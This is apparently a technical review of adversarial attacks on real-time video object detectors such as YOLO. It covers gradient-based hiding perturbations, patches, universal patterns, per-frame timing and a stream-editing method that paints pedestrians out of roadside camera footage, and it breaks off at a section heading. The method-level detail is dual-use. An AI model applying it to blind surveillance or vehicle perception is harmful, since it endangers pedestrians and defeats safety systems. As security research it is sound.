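# Adversarial attacks on video object detection in real time and in the physical world

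## Video detectors, digital cloaks and physical patches

An object detector is a model that takes an image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a class such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score. On video it does this frame by frame, and surveillance software, robots and driver-assistance systems act on the results. An adversarial attack on a detector is a change to its input, computed to make the boxes wrong. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report one that is not there. Research on adversarial attacks started around 2014 with image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, and extended to detectors a few years later. These attacks can work almost perfectly on image files but are much harder to carry out against a running camera.

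### From a frame to boxes

Many published attacks target detectors of the YOLO family. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) replaced the slow multi-stage detectors of the time with one neural network that predicts boxes from pixels in a single pass. The network divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and predicts two candidate boxes for each cell, 98 in all. Each candidate consists of four numbers for its centre, width and height, plus a confidence value that reflects how likely the box is to contain any object and how well it fits. For each cell, the network also outputs the probability of each class, such as person, dog or bus, given that the cell contains an object. Multiplying a candidate's confidence by a class probability gives its score for that class.

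Later versions kept the scheme and enlarged it. YOLOv3, the target in much of the older attack literature, uses three grids of different resolutions. For an input of 416 by 416 pixels, it outputs 10,647 candidates, each with 85 values: four for the box, one for confidence and 80 for the classes (Wu, Yunas and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Detection*).

Nearly all of these candidates lie on background or duplicate each other, and two filters remove them. The first, the confidence threshold, discards every candidate that scores below it. The second, non-maximum suppression (NMS), keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. NMS measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In the current software of Ultralytics,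 the company that maintains the most widely used YOLO versions, the default confidence threshold is 0.25 and the default IoU limit is 0.5.

Suppose three candidates cover the same pedestrian. The first has a confidence of 0.60 and a person probability of 0.70, so its score is 0.42. The other two score 0.36 and 0.12. The threshold of 0.25 removes the third, NMS removes the second because it overlaps the higher-scoring first, and one box appears on the screen. Now a perturbation, a small computed change to the pixels, lowers the first candidate's confidence from 0.60 to 0.30. Its score drops to 0.21, so the threshold removes it. NMS then keeps the second candidate, and a box with a score of 0.36 appears in nearly the same place. A hiding attack therefore has to push every candidate on the object below the threshold, though not far below it.

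YOLO26, the newest generation, has no separate confidence value. At an input size of 640 pixels, it produces 8,400 candidates, each with one score per class. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, trained it with two output heads, one that needs NMS and one that learns to give a single box per object without it. Their paper treats the NMS-free head as the default, but according to Ultralytics' *New Release* notes for version 8.4.142, NMS is the default because that path is slightly more accurate. The choice matters less for a hiding attack than it might seem, because Ultralytics applies a confidence threshold on both paths.

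At 30 frames per second, the time available to process each frame (the frame budget) is about 33 milliseconds. Jocher and colleagues measured processing times of 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds per image on an NVIDIA T4 graphics processor, depending on model size.

### The gradient attack

Training a detector means showing it images with known contents and adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. The basic attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead. It calculates each pixel's effect on the loss with the same calculus that training uses for each weight.

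Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, described the iterative form of this method for classifiers. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, adapted it to detectors. Their hiding version starts from x′₀ = x and repeats this update:

x′ₜ₊₁ = Clip[ x′ₜ − α · sign( ∇L(x′ₜ, ∅; θ) ) ]

- x is the original frame, and x′ₜ is the altered frame after t steps.
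- θ stands for the model's weights, which stay as they are.
- L is the part of the training loss that concerns whether objects are present. The symbol ∅ means that the attacker computes it as if the right answer were "no objects at all".
- ∇L is the gradient, a list with one entry for every pixel value, giving how fast the loss rises as that value rises.
- sign keeps only the direction of each entry, plus or minus, and drops its size.
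- α is the step size.
- Clip pulls every pixel value back to within a limit ε of its original value, and into the valid range from 0 to 255.

With α = 2 and ε = 8, a pixel value of 120 may go to 118, 116, 114 and then 112, where it stops even if the gradient still points downwards. No single change is noticeable, but the attack works because hundreds of thousands of them push the loss in the same direction.

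Small changes to the rule produce the other attacks. Replacing the minus sign with a plus drives the output away from "no objects" and fills the frame with false boxes. Replacing ∅ with correct boxes that have wrong labels, and using the full loss, makes the detector label a stop sign as an umbrella.

### Perturbation, patch and overlay

The update rule does not specify which pixels the attacker may change. Wu and colleagues distinguish three cases with short formulas. In these formulas, δ is the computed pattern, m is a mask that equals 1 inside a chosen region and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

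| Type | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full-image perturbation | x′ = x + δ | Adds a faint pattern to the whole frame |
| Patch | x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ | Replaces one region with the pattern |
| Masked overlay | x′ = x + m ⊙ δ | Adds a faint pattern to one region only |

Two of the three kinds of attack add something to the picture, usually within the limit ε so that people do not notice. One of these is the universal perturbation, a pattern δ that the attacker computes once, in advance, and adds to every frame. The other kind of attack, a patch, covers part of the picture. Its pixels can take any colour, so it is plainly visible, but it is the only one of the three with an obvious physical counterpart, such as a sticker, a poster or a printed shirt.

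Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, also distinguish attacks by whether they act before or after the camera records the image. Physical attacks change the object or the camera's optics beforehand, for instance with a translucent film over the lens. Digital attacks alter the recorded pixels, which gives the attacker exact control over each one but requires access to the file or video stream. Physical attackers don't need that access, but they lose the exact control.

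A digital cloak is a perturbation added to a photo or video after it is recorded, so that a model fails to recognise what is shown. The best-known example is Fawkes, a program that computer scientists at the University of Chicago released in 2020. It slightly alters portrait photos before their owner posts them. If a company later collects the photos to train a face-recognition model, the model learns misleading features for that person and tends not to recognise them in new, unaltered pictures. Fawkes attacks recognition through the training data, which is different from hiding a person from a detector. It is still a useful example of an attack under easy conditions, because the owner has time to edit the file and the edited pixels reach the model without passing through another camera.

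### How researchers count success

The usual measure of a detector's accuracy is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, the tester ranks all the boxes by confidence and works down the list. Precision is the share of boxes so far that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision summarises the curve they trace, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes. A box counts as a match only if it overlaps the real object by a required amount. The standard score on COCO, a benchmark with 80 classes of everyday objects, averages over several overlap requirements, some of them strict. This is one reason the best YOLO26 model reaches only 57.5 on COCO, while the much older YOLOv3 scores above 80 on the easier PASCAL VOC benchmark.

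Attack papers report how far mAP falls, which is an indirect measure of whether a particular person in a video stays hidden. mAP can fall because the detector misses objects, adds false boxes or changes labels. It can also stay high when the detector misses that person.

The attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack works, is a more direct measure, provided that the trial is clearly defined. For hiding attacks, Chow and colleagues report the share of objects detected in the clean image that no box covers after the attack. For appearing attacks, they report the share of images that have more boxes than before. The two percentages have different denominators, so they should not be ranked together. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) leaves success rates out of its comparison because each paper defines success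 differently. The definition matters even more on video. An attack that works on 90 percent of frames still leaves about three detections per second at 30 frames per second, which may be enough for an alarm or for a tracker that links boxes across frames.

A single-frame result may not show how an attack affects the product that uses the detector. An attack succeeds at the system level when it changes what the whole product does or displays, such as when a car fails to brake or an operator's screen shows no one.

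### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack the attacker has the target model itself, including its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. In a transfer attack the attacker computes the pattern on a surrogate, a model that is available, and uses it against a different one. The hope is that both models share the same weakness. (There are also attacks that send many trial images to the target and learn from its answers, but Nguyen and colleagues note that some of these need 5,000 to 100,000 queries, which a defender could easily notice.)

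White-box and transfer results can differ greatly. Chow and colleagues computed perturbations on one version of YOLOv3, with ten steps per image and a limit of about 8 out of 255 brightness levels, and then tested the same altered PASCAL VOC images on other detectors.

| Detector tested | mAP on clean images | mAP on images computed against the first YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, the attacked version | 83.43 | 0.56 |
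| YOLOv3 with a different backbone network | 71.84 | 60.13 |
| SSD300 | 76.11 | 72.70 |
| SSD512 | 79.83 | 73.86 |
| Faster R-CNN | 67.37 | 55.57 |

The attack ruined the accuracy of the model it was made for but lowered that of SSD300, another single-pass detector, by about three points. The choice of surrogate mattered, as perturbations computed on SSD300 reduced the first YOLOv3's accuracy to 56.87. That is a real loss, though a detector at that level still finds most objects.

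Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern with another attack, on 500 COCO images. A small YOLOv3 lost 43 percent of its mAP when the attacker had full access, and 4 percent on average when the perturbations came from six other detectors. Perturbations made with several surrogates together transferred better than those made with two, and recent detectors lost less than older ones. The attack was fairly mild, which may explain part of the apparently poor transfer. Even with full access, it reduced the mAP of DETR, a transformer-based detector, by only 8 percent.

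Results also depend on the experimental set-up. When Nguyen and colleagues reimplemented the attack of Chow and colleagues and ran it for ten steps, YOLOv3's score on COCO fell from 52.8 to 21.7. In Chow and colleagues' own test, their YOLOv3's score fell from 54.2 to 3.5, even under a slightly tighter pixel limit.

### The capture chain

A pattern that starts in the physical world has to get from a file to the detector's input. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write the image that finally reaches the model as x + R(M(δ), c). Here M is manufacture, R is the re-sampling of the scene by a camera, and c stands for the conditions at that moment. The steps of this capture chain are:

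1. A printer or screen reproduces the pattern, with limited colours and resolution. Paper or fabric changes it further.
2. Light and weather shift its colours and contrast.
3. Distance shrinks it, the viewing angle skews it, cloth folds it and movement blurs it.
4. The lens softens and distorts the image.
5. The sensor turns light into a limited number of pixels and adds noise.
6. The camera's image processing adjusts brightness, colour and sharpness.
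7. Compression discards fine detail to save storage or bandwidth.
8. The detection software resizes the frame to the model's input size.

Resizing alone can considerably weaken an adversarial pattern. Shrinking a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 640 reduces a shirt print from 60 pixels wide to 20. Chow and colleagues tested a much smaller reduction, from 416 pixels to 352, on adversarial images that had left YOLOv3 with an mAP of 0.56. Resizing raised the mAP to 25.26, still far below the 82.71 for clean images at that size.

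In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed. They used an office printer and a phone camera under ordinary indoor light, then gave the cropped photos to an image classifier. When each pixel could change by at most 16 brightness levels, printing and photographing undid 12.5 percent of the successful attacks made in a single large step, 40 percent of those made iteratively, and 72 percent of those made by an iterative variant that aimed at one specific wrong label. Attacks that tuned the pixels more finely to each other survived less often. Conditions were close to ideal, with flat paper, a camera pointed nearly straight at it, and nothing moving. Later physical attacks mostly used visible patches instead of faint perturbations. These patches were often optimised for their average effect over many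 simulated views, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT).

Attacks on working cameras thus face two separate problems, speed and physical survival. Someone altering a live stream can control the pixels exactly but has almost no time to do so. Chow and colleagues needed 0.98 seconds per image for the ten-step attack on YOLOv3, including detection, and a camera running at 30 frames per second delivers about 29 more frames in that time. The maker of a printed pattern can spend days computing it but cannot correct it afterwards. The pattern has to work through every step of the capture chain, often against a model that its maker has never had access to. Patterns on screens and projectors that change during the attack face both problems.

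## Computing a new perturbation for each frame of a live video

The most direct way to attack a live video is to rerun the gradient attack on every frame as it arrives. Wu and colleagues built such a system and presented it as the first real-time attack on object detectors. It is an appearing attack, in which the attacker marks a region of the picture and YOLOv3 or YOLOv4 reports nonexistent objects there. Their timings show how far this kind of attack fell short of an ordinary camera's frame rate.

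### The loss and the mask

A YOLOv3 candidate turns into a box when its score, confidence times class probability, passes the threshold. Wu and colleagues made that product the thing to maximise. For candidate i, the network outputs a raw number cᵢ for confidence and another, pᵢₜ, for the target class t. The sigmoid function σ squeezes each into the range from 0 to 1, and the score is

sᵢ = σ(cᵢ) · σ(pᵢₜ)

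The attack comes in three variants, which differ in how they combine the scores:

- L = maxᵢ sᵢ raises only the candidate that is already closest to becoming a box, and produces a single false object of the chosen class.
- L = Σᵢ sᵢ raises all candidates at once and produces several false objects of the chosen class.
- L = Σᵢ Σⱼ σ(cᵢ) · σ(pᵢⱼ) also adds up over all classes j, and produces a mixture of false objects.

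A candidate on bare tarmac might have a raw confidence of −4 and a raw class value of 0. The sigmoid turns these into 0.018 and 0.5, so the score is 0.018 × 0.5 = 0.009. If the perturbation raises the raw confidence to 0, the score becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is at the usual threshold.

Each iteration runs the detector forwards to get the scores, then backwards to get the gradient. It then changes the pattern by the usual clipped step, this time upwards because the attacker wants the score to rise. The system adds the pattern to the frame only inside a mask, which the attacker draws by hand on a web page and can change while the video runs. The program computes the gradient for the whole frame whatever the mask, so a larger mask, an odd shape or several separate regions take no extra time.

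Mask size affects whether the attack works. With a pixel limit of 8 brightness levels and a step of 2, a region of 64 by 64 pixels, about 2.4 percent of the 416 by 416 input, was enough. Regions of 32 by 32 pixels often failed, and those smaller than 16 by 16 never worked. Long, narrow regions did about as well as square ones of the same area. Pixel limits of 2 or 4 levels lowered the success rate considerably, as did steps larger than 4.

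### How Wu and colleagues tested it

Wu and colleagues tried the attack on a computer's own camera, on a robot in the Gazebo simulator, and on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The camera test used detectors trained on the everyday objects in COCO, while both robot tests used detectors they trained on traffic signs. In every case one server ran both the attack and the detector, so the attack had access to the model's weights and to each frame before detection. The tests therefore show that the computation works, but provide little evidence about how an outsider would get that access.

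The live runs were demonstrations, and the success rates and timings come from the 5,823 still photos in the PASCAL VOC 2012 validation set. The attack counts as successful on a photo if at least one false object appears within a set number of iterations. It succeeded on roughly 90 percent of photos within 20 iterations according to the paper's abstract, or within 30 according to its detailed results.

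On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018, one iteration took 41 milliseconds, ten took 410 and twenty took 780. The average effort depended on the size of the overlay and the number of false boxes wanted:

| Overlay size | One box | Three boxes | Five boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 pixels | 7.47 iterations, 306 ms | 12.03 iterations, 493 ms | 13.62 iterations, 558 ms |
| 128 × 128 pixels | 4.40 iterations, 180 ms | 7.64 iterations, 313 ms | 10.20 iterations, 418 ms |

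These figures are for creating false objects, not for hiding real ones. Creating a false object requires raising only one candidate above the threshold, whichever is easiest, whereas hiding an object requires suppressing every candidate. Hiding could well take more iterations, but the experiment does not show how many.

### The frame budget

A video at 30 frames per second allows 33 milliseconds per frame, so running ten iterations on each frame would leave about 3.3 milliseconds for each forward and backward pass. The measured time per iteration is 41 milliseconds, which is about twelve times too slow and longer than the time available for the whole frame. Creating one box with the smaller overlay takes 306 milliseconds, during which the camera delivers nine more frames.

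The attacker has less than 33 milliseconds to compute the pattern, because unpacking the frame, adding the pattern and passing the result on must happen in the same interval. A slower camera, running at 10 frames per second, extends the interval to 100 milliseconds, which is enough for two iterations on that card.

The average iteration count also makes the attack look faster than it would be on a stream. Producing one false box took 7.47 iterations on average, but about one photo in ten still had none after 20 or 30. On video, the false object disappears during such difficult frames.

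### Making the computation cheaper

Consecutive video frames look similar, so a perturbation that worked on the last frame should nearly work on the next. The live version of Wu and colleagues' attack therefore keeps the old perturbation and continues to improve it. They report near real-time performance on an ordinary laptop processor, but give no frame rate or success rate for that run.

Attacks on single-object trackers, models that follow one chosen object through a video, provide a better measurement. *SPARK* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2019) compared a fresh ten-iteration attack on every frame with an incremental attack that adds small corrections to the perturbations from earlier frames. Both attacks were meant to pull the tracker's box to a position the attacker chose. The fresh attack took 326 milliseconds per frame and succeeded 69.6 percent of the time. The incremental attack took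 an average of 2.25 iterations and 62.1 milliseconds per frame, and succeeded 78.9 percent of the time with a much fainter perturbation.

That is five times as fast with no loss of effect, though 62 milliseconds is still nearly two frames. If the overlay attack cut its iterations by the same proportion, it would need about 1.7 per box, or 70 milliseconds on the RTX 2080 Ti. This estimate is rough because a tracker is a different target.

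A perturbation reused from earlier frames needs regular updates. When Guo and colleagues computed a perturbation on every tenth frame and left it unchanged in between, the attack's success rate fell from 69.6 to 53.7 percent. Reuse is fairly easy when the attack creates a false object at a fixed place in the picture. Hiding a person is harder because the perturbation has to follow them as they walk, turn and pass behind things, and a moving camera also changes the background.

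An attacker can also prepare a starting point before the video begins. *ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) computed perturbations for a set of sample images, picked the one that correlated best with all the others, and used it to start the attack on each new image. This made a standard iterative attack converge up to 12 times faster. The targets were image classifiers. On tiny pictures of handwritten digits, the method processed 1,250 images per second, and every attack produced the chosen wrong label. On ImageNet, whose ordinary photos are more like video frames, it processed 16 images per second, about half the frame rate of a normal camera, and 60 percent of attacks succeeded.

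The attacker can use fewer iterations by stopping early and accepting more failures, or by using a larger overlay, which reduced the average for one box from 7.47 iterations to 4.40. In the tracker experiments, a one-step attack on each frame succeeded only 8 percent of the time. Making the step bigger does not help much, since steps above 4 already weakened the overlay attack.

Lowering the input resolution would speed up each iteration, because the work in a detector grows roughly with the number of pixels. Shrinking the input from 416 to 320 pixels a side would cut the computation by about 40 percent and bring an iteration on the RTX 2080 Ti down to perhaps 24 milliseconds. But the target detector's owner chooses its resolution, so an attacker who computes at a smaller size has to enlarge the pattern afterwards, and tests by Chow and colleagues showed that resizing degrades fine patterns.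 Newer detectors also tend to use higher resolutions. YOLO26 normally works at 640 pixels a side, or 2.4 times as many pixels in total as in the overlay experiments.

Computing the perturbation on a small, fast surrogate model turns the attack into a transfer attack, which is usually much less effective. A small surrogate from the same model family as the target might work better, but the attacker would still lose much of the advantage of knowing the target.

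**Newer models and hardware.** The RTX 2080 Ti is eight years old, and both GPUs and detectors have become faster since. The attack doesn't change the detector's weights, so the backward pass only computes gradients for the pixels, which takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. YOLO26 takes 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds per image on a T4, which also dates from 2018, so ten iterations would take 34 milliseconds for the smallest model and 236 for the largest. The smallest model is therefore almost exactly at the frame budget on old hardware and should fit within it on a current card.

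This estimate is probably optimistic, because benchmark timings usually come from software that is tuned to run finished models and does not compute gradients. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) had to use separate software for the gradients. It attacked YOLOv10, YOLO26 and the transformer-based RT-DETR, making them output false boxes meant to overload the tracker that processes their detections. The detectors ran on a fast inference engine on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles, while the gradients were computed in PyTorch, a general research framework.

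On the Jetson, the smallest YOLO26 and a simple tracker processed 99 percent of frames within about 7 milliseconds, even under a mild attack. The frame-by-frame version of the attack took 40 gradient steps for the YOLO models and 60 for RT-DETR. To fit 40 steps into 33 milliseconds, each step could take only about 0.8 milliseconds. The published timings cover the detector and the tracker but not these steps. Gu and colleagues considered a universal perturbation, computed in advance, more realistic for live frames.

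Handling the frames also takes time. In *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026) ran the largest YOLO26 on an A100, a data-centre processor far more powerful than a T4. Loading a frame and finding the people in it took 36 to 46 milliseconds, even with the model's input reduced to 352 pixels. The same model's benchmark time on a T4 is 11.8 milliseconds at 640 pixels. Larger video frames took longer although the model's input size stayed the same, so much of the time probably went into reading and resizing them. An attack that seems fast enough from benchmark times can therefore exceed the time available per frame before it has computed any gradient.

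### Training a network to produce the perturbation

The attacker can also avoid iterations entirely by training a second neural network, a generator, that takes a clean frame and outputs an altered one. The optimisation happens during training, so each frame needs only one forward pass through the generator during the attack.

Wei, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, trained such a generator on 5,011 photos to make Faster R-CNN mislabel the regions it had picked out as possible objects. The generator was also trained to scramble the detector's feature maps, the intermediate results it uses to identify what is in the picture, especially where there were objects. To keep the changes faint, training penalised differences from the original and included a discriminator, another network that is trained to distinguish altered pictures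 from clean ones and so forces the generator to make less noticeable changes.

They compared the generator with Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an iterative attack that often needs 150 to 200 iterations per image:

| Photos tested | Faster R-CNN, mAP | SSD300, mAP | Time per photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70 | 0.68 | – |
| Altered by DAG | 0.05 | 0.64 | 9.3 s |
| Altered by the generator | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 s |

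The generator did as much damage to Faster R-CNN as DAG did and was over 900 times faster. It also worked on SSD300, which DAG hardly affected. Both detectors extracted features with the same backbone, VGG16, so scrambling those features for one also disturbed the other. Current YOLO models have different backbones, so the result does not show that the attack would carry over to them.

The generator's speed is less certain than the table suggests. Ten milliseconds per photo would fit easily into the frame budget, but the paper lists 0.3 seconds in its results for video, where the generator brought Faster R-CNN from 0.43 to 0.03 and SSD300 from 0.50 to 0.06. At 0.3 seconds per frame, it would be no faster than the overlay attack. An illustrated example gives 2 seconds for the generator and 59 for DAG. Ten milliseconds is still the most believable figure for current equipment, because a single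 forward pass can run on the same fast inference software as the detector.

The training also rewarded wrong labels, so part of the fall in mAP may come from people whom the detector still boxes but labels as something else, such as a potted plant. A wrong label would help an intruder if the alarm responds only to people, but not if it responds to anything that moves. The attacker also has to retrain the generator when the owner changes the detector. Still, computing time is no longer the main obstacle for an attacker who knows the model and can prepare.

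### Throughput and delay

A system can process 30 frames per second and still deliver each one late. Throughput is the number of frames it outputs per second, and delay is the time each frame spends in the system.

An attacker can increase throughput by adding hardware. If one RTX 2080 Ti needs 306 milliseconds per frame, ten of them working on successive frames can output more than 30 frames per second. The video looks smooth, but every frame arrives about 0.3 seconds late. Someone watching a surveillance screen might never notice if the delay stays constant, but a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about four metres in that time.

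Having graphics cards take turns on frames also reduces the benefit of reusing earlier perturbations. While one card works on a frame, another is still working on the frame before it. The newest finished perturbation is about ten frames old, so reusing it saves fewer iterations.

The attacker can avoid the delay by letting frames through at once and adding whatever pattern is ready, though that pattern was computed for an older frame. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes this problem for streams in general, where the attacker sees only past data and can change only what is still to come. Its main example is speech. In video, a pattern that is 0.3 seconds old may still work on footage of a quiet corridor, where little has changed, but is likely to fail on footage from a turning robot's camera.

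The effect of an added delay depends on how the product's software is organised. Gu and colleagues timed the detector and tracker one after the other, so extra time in either stage lengthened the total. In a pipelined system, the stages work on different frames at the same time, so the slowest stage sets the frame rate and a slowdown elsewhere may not cause any frames to be lost. An attack that runs before the detector in such a system also lowers the frame rate only if it is the slowest stage, but it delays every frame.

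### If the attacker can change the stream, why not replace the frame?

All these attacks need write access to the stream before it reaches the detector. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) explicitly assumes this access, along with full knowledge of the model and its training data. An obvious objection is that an attacker with write access could instead replace some of the pixels completely, for instance with old footage of an empty street, which requires no gradients or knowledge of the detector.

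The August 2026 study by Hasan and colleagues puts the objection to the test. It assumes the same write access, but instead of computing a perturbation it paints the pedestrians out. For each frame from a fixed roadside camera, the program does the following:

1. An ordinary object detector finds the people and draws boxes around them.
2. For each box, the program looks back for the most recent frame in which no detected person overlapped that area, and copies the background from there.
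3. It pastes the copy over the person and fades its edges into the surroundings. It tries several widths for the faded border and keeps the one with the least visible seam.
4. It repeats this for everyone in the frame and passes the result on.

If no earlier frame shows the area empty, the person stays in the picture.

Hasan and colleagues took one frame every two seconds from 28 daytime videos of an intersection in Clemson, South Carolina, for a total of 191 test frames at two resolutions. Each frame was one trial, which counted as a success only if the detector no longer found any of the pedestrians it had found before.

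| Detector and frame size | Fall in detections | Frames with no pedestrian detected |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO26x, 1280 × 720 | 97.59% | 94.48% |
| YOLO26x, 1920 × 1080 | 91.21% | 88.96% |
| Faster R-CNN, both sizes | about 87% | 70.55% to 74.69% |

Some of the failures had little to do with the method. Faster R-CNN often detected pedestrians where there were none, and it detected them again after the program replaced those spots with the same empty background. At the higher resolution, YOLO26x detected more people, and the program lacked a clean background for some of them.

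The whole process took 0.074 to 0.172 seconds per frame on the A100. With YOLO26x it stayed just under 0.1 seconds, which Hasan and colleagues give as the maximum delay for safety messages between vehicles and roadside equipment. The process is still two to five times too slow to keep up with 30 frames per second on a single processor. Hasan and colleagues call it near real time, which is fair. Finding the people took about half of the time with YOLO26x, and a smaller detector would shorten that part.

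The times cannot be compared directly with those of the overlay attack, which ran on a much weaker graphics card and created objects instead of removing them. The study does support the objection, because painting people out worked on most frames and against two quite different detectors, without access to the weights of either. It also hides the pedestrian from a human operator, which a faint perturbation cannot do.

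The success rates should be treated with some caution. They exclude frames for which no clean background was available. The same detector appears to have located the pedestrians and checked the result, but a real target detector might find someone the attacker's detector had missed. The test frames were two seconds apart, so the experiment could not show whether the patches flicker between consecutive frames, which a viewer or a tracker might detect.

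Replacing content can be even simpler when the target accepts uploaded video files. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used the alpha channel, a transparency layer in some video formats, to hide a second scene in a video. Media players showed one scene, while detectors received the hidden one because they discard the alpha channel. All five detectors tested responded to the hidden scene every time, but the method works only in greyscale and with formats that store transparency.

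An attacker might still choose a small perturbation, most clearly when the camera moves. The removal method copies the background from the same position in an earlier frame, so it needs a nearly fixed view. On a robot or a car, the old pixels would show a different place. A perturbation needs no clean background, so it can also work on someone who has been standing in the picture since the recording began.

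Another reason to use a perturbation is that people may be watching the same video. If a guard can see the entrance both through a window and on a screen, a visitor missing from the screen reveals the attack. With a perturbation, the picture looks normal and only the automatic alarm fails. The 2018 study of video classifiers described this kind of selective attack, in which the system misclassifies one type of action and recognises all others as usual. The advantage is clearer for false objects, because viewers would see a stop sign pasted into the picture but not an overlay that only the detector classifies as a stop sign.

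Avoiding forensic software is a weaker reason than it may seem. Hasan and colleagues tested three publicly available families of tamper-detection models on their altered frames, and all performed at about the level of guessing. None had been trained on this kind of editing, so a specialised model might do better. Hasan and colleagues propose cryptographic protection of the frames as a possible defence. If the camera signs each frame before an attacker can reach it, the receiver can detect any later change, from a perturbation of one brightness level to a missing pedestrian.

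## One perturbation prepared in advance for every frame

An attacker can also run the slow gradient steps before the video starts and add the resulting universal perturbation to every frame. Adding it takes almost no time, but the attack is weaker because the perturbation does not depend on what the frame shows.

*TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested both options on the same detector, a YOLOv3 with the small MobileNet backbone. Without an attack, the detector had an mAP of 72.51 on PASCAL VOC photos. Optimising a separate perturbation for each photo took 0.37 seconds per photo and lowered the mAP to 0.58. The universal perturbation took 8 hours to train, but adding it to a photo took only 0.00136 seconds. It lowered the mAP to 20.44.

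A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers eleven frames in the 0.37 seconds the per-image attack needs for one. The prepared perturbation takes 0.00136 seconds, about 4 percent of the time between frames. Training takes eight hours but soon saves time overall, because the per-image attack would need that long to process about 78,000 frames, or 43 minutes of video.

### Training the pattern

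The per-image attack changes one picture until the detector finds nothing in it. The universal version goes through a large collection of pictures and keeps changing the same pattern δ:

1. Add the current pattern to the next training image x.
2. Run the detector on x + δ and compute the small change to the pattern that would bring the output closer to "no objects".
3. Add that change to δ.
4. Clip every value of δ to the range from −ε to ε, so that the pattern stays faint.
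5. Continue with the next image. Stop when a chosen share of the objects in the training images has vanished, or after a fixed number of passes.

Chow and colleagues trained the perturbation on 12,800 photos in up to 50 passes. It could change each pixel by up to about 8 brightness levels, as in the per-image attack, but the steps were 80 times smaller, so no single photo could alter the perturbation much. If the training ran for all 50 passes, it processed 640,000 images in eight hours, or one every 45 milliseconds, compared with about 37 milliseconds for each of the ten steps in the per-image attack. Computing the gradient therefore takes no less time, but the attacker does it in advance and reuses the result.

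In mathematical terms, the attacker looks for the one pattern that gives the lowest average loss:

minimise over δ: (1/N) · Σₙ L(xₙ + δ, ∅; θ), with every value of δ between −ε and ε

Here N is the number of training images, and L, ∅ and θ have the same meaning as in the per-image attack. That attack solves N separate problems, each with its own δₙ. It could use the same pattern every time, so its best possible result is never worse than that of the universal attack. It is usually much better, because the most effective pattern differs between images. Suppose that darkening a certain pixel lowers the detector's scores in three photos and raises them in a fourth. The per-image attack can darken the pixel in the first three and brighten it in the fourth, while a universal pattern that darkens it also raises the scores in the fourth. The attacker also cannot concentrate a universal pattern on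 the objects, since they may appear anywhere in the frame.

The loss of strength varied considerably between detectors. The table gives the mAP after each TOG attack. One of the two mislabelling attacks used the wrong label that the detector ranked second most likely, and the other used the one it ranked least likely.

| Detector and data | Clean | Hiding | False objects | Second likeliest label | Least likely label | Universal hiding |
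|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet backbone, VOC | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 4.58 | 1.73 | 14.16 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet backbone, VOC | 72.51 | 0.58 | 3.37 | 3.75 | 0.45 | 20.44 |
| SSD300, VOC | 78.09 | 5.58 | 7.34 | 2.81 | 0.78 | 31.80 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 9.90 | 8.34 | 2.22 | 0.77 | 46.17 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet backbone, COCO | 54.89 | 0.51 | 5.89 | 7.02 | 0.90 | 12.73 |

SSD512 kept 58 percent of its accuracy under the universal attack, while the Darknet version of YOLOv3 kept 17 percent on the same photos. The per-image hiding attack was also somewhat less effective against the SSD models, so hiding objects from them may be harder.

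These are averages over unrelated photos. On video, failures would probably persist from frame to frame, because neither the pattern nor the scene changes much. If the pattern fails to hide a person standing at a door, it will probably keep failing until the person moves. The pattern is also designed to remove every box, and an operator may well notice that a busy street suddenly has no cars or people marked on it.

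### A "black-box" attack trained on its target

Chow and colleagues call the universal attack black-box because the attacker only adds a finished pattern when the video runs and needs nothing more from the detector. But they trained a separate pattern for each detector with full access to its weights, which makes the attack white-box by the usual definition. In their later comparison of detectors, they describe all attacks on detectors as white-box because computing the perturbation requires the weights, and count only transfer attacks as black-box.

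The *TOG* report includes a small test of this kind, on one photo of a person riding a bicycle. A universal pattern trained on SSD300 also hid both objects from SSD512. On the two YOLOv3 models, it caused errors such as extra boxes or wrong labels but did not hide the cyclist. It had some effect on all three detectors, while the per-image hiding perturbation had no effect on the Darknet version of YOLOv3. A pattern that works on many images might rely on weaknesses that many models share, but one photo is very little evidence for that.

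The later comparison used the whole test set but tested only per-image perturbations. Those computed on SSD300 lowered SSD512's score from 79.83 to 38.79 and the MobileNet version of YOLOv3's from 71.84 to 42.85, though both detectors still found many objects.

### When the attacker does not know where a clip begins

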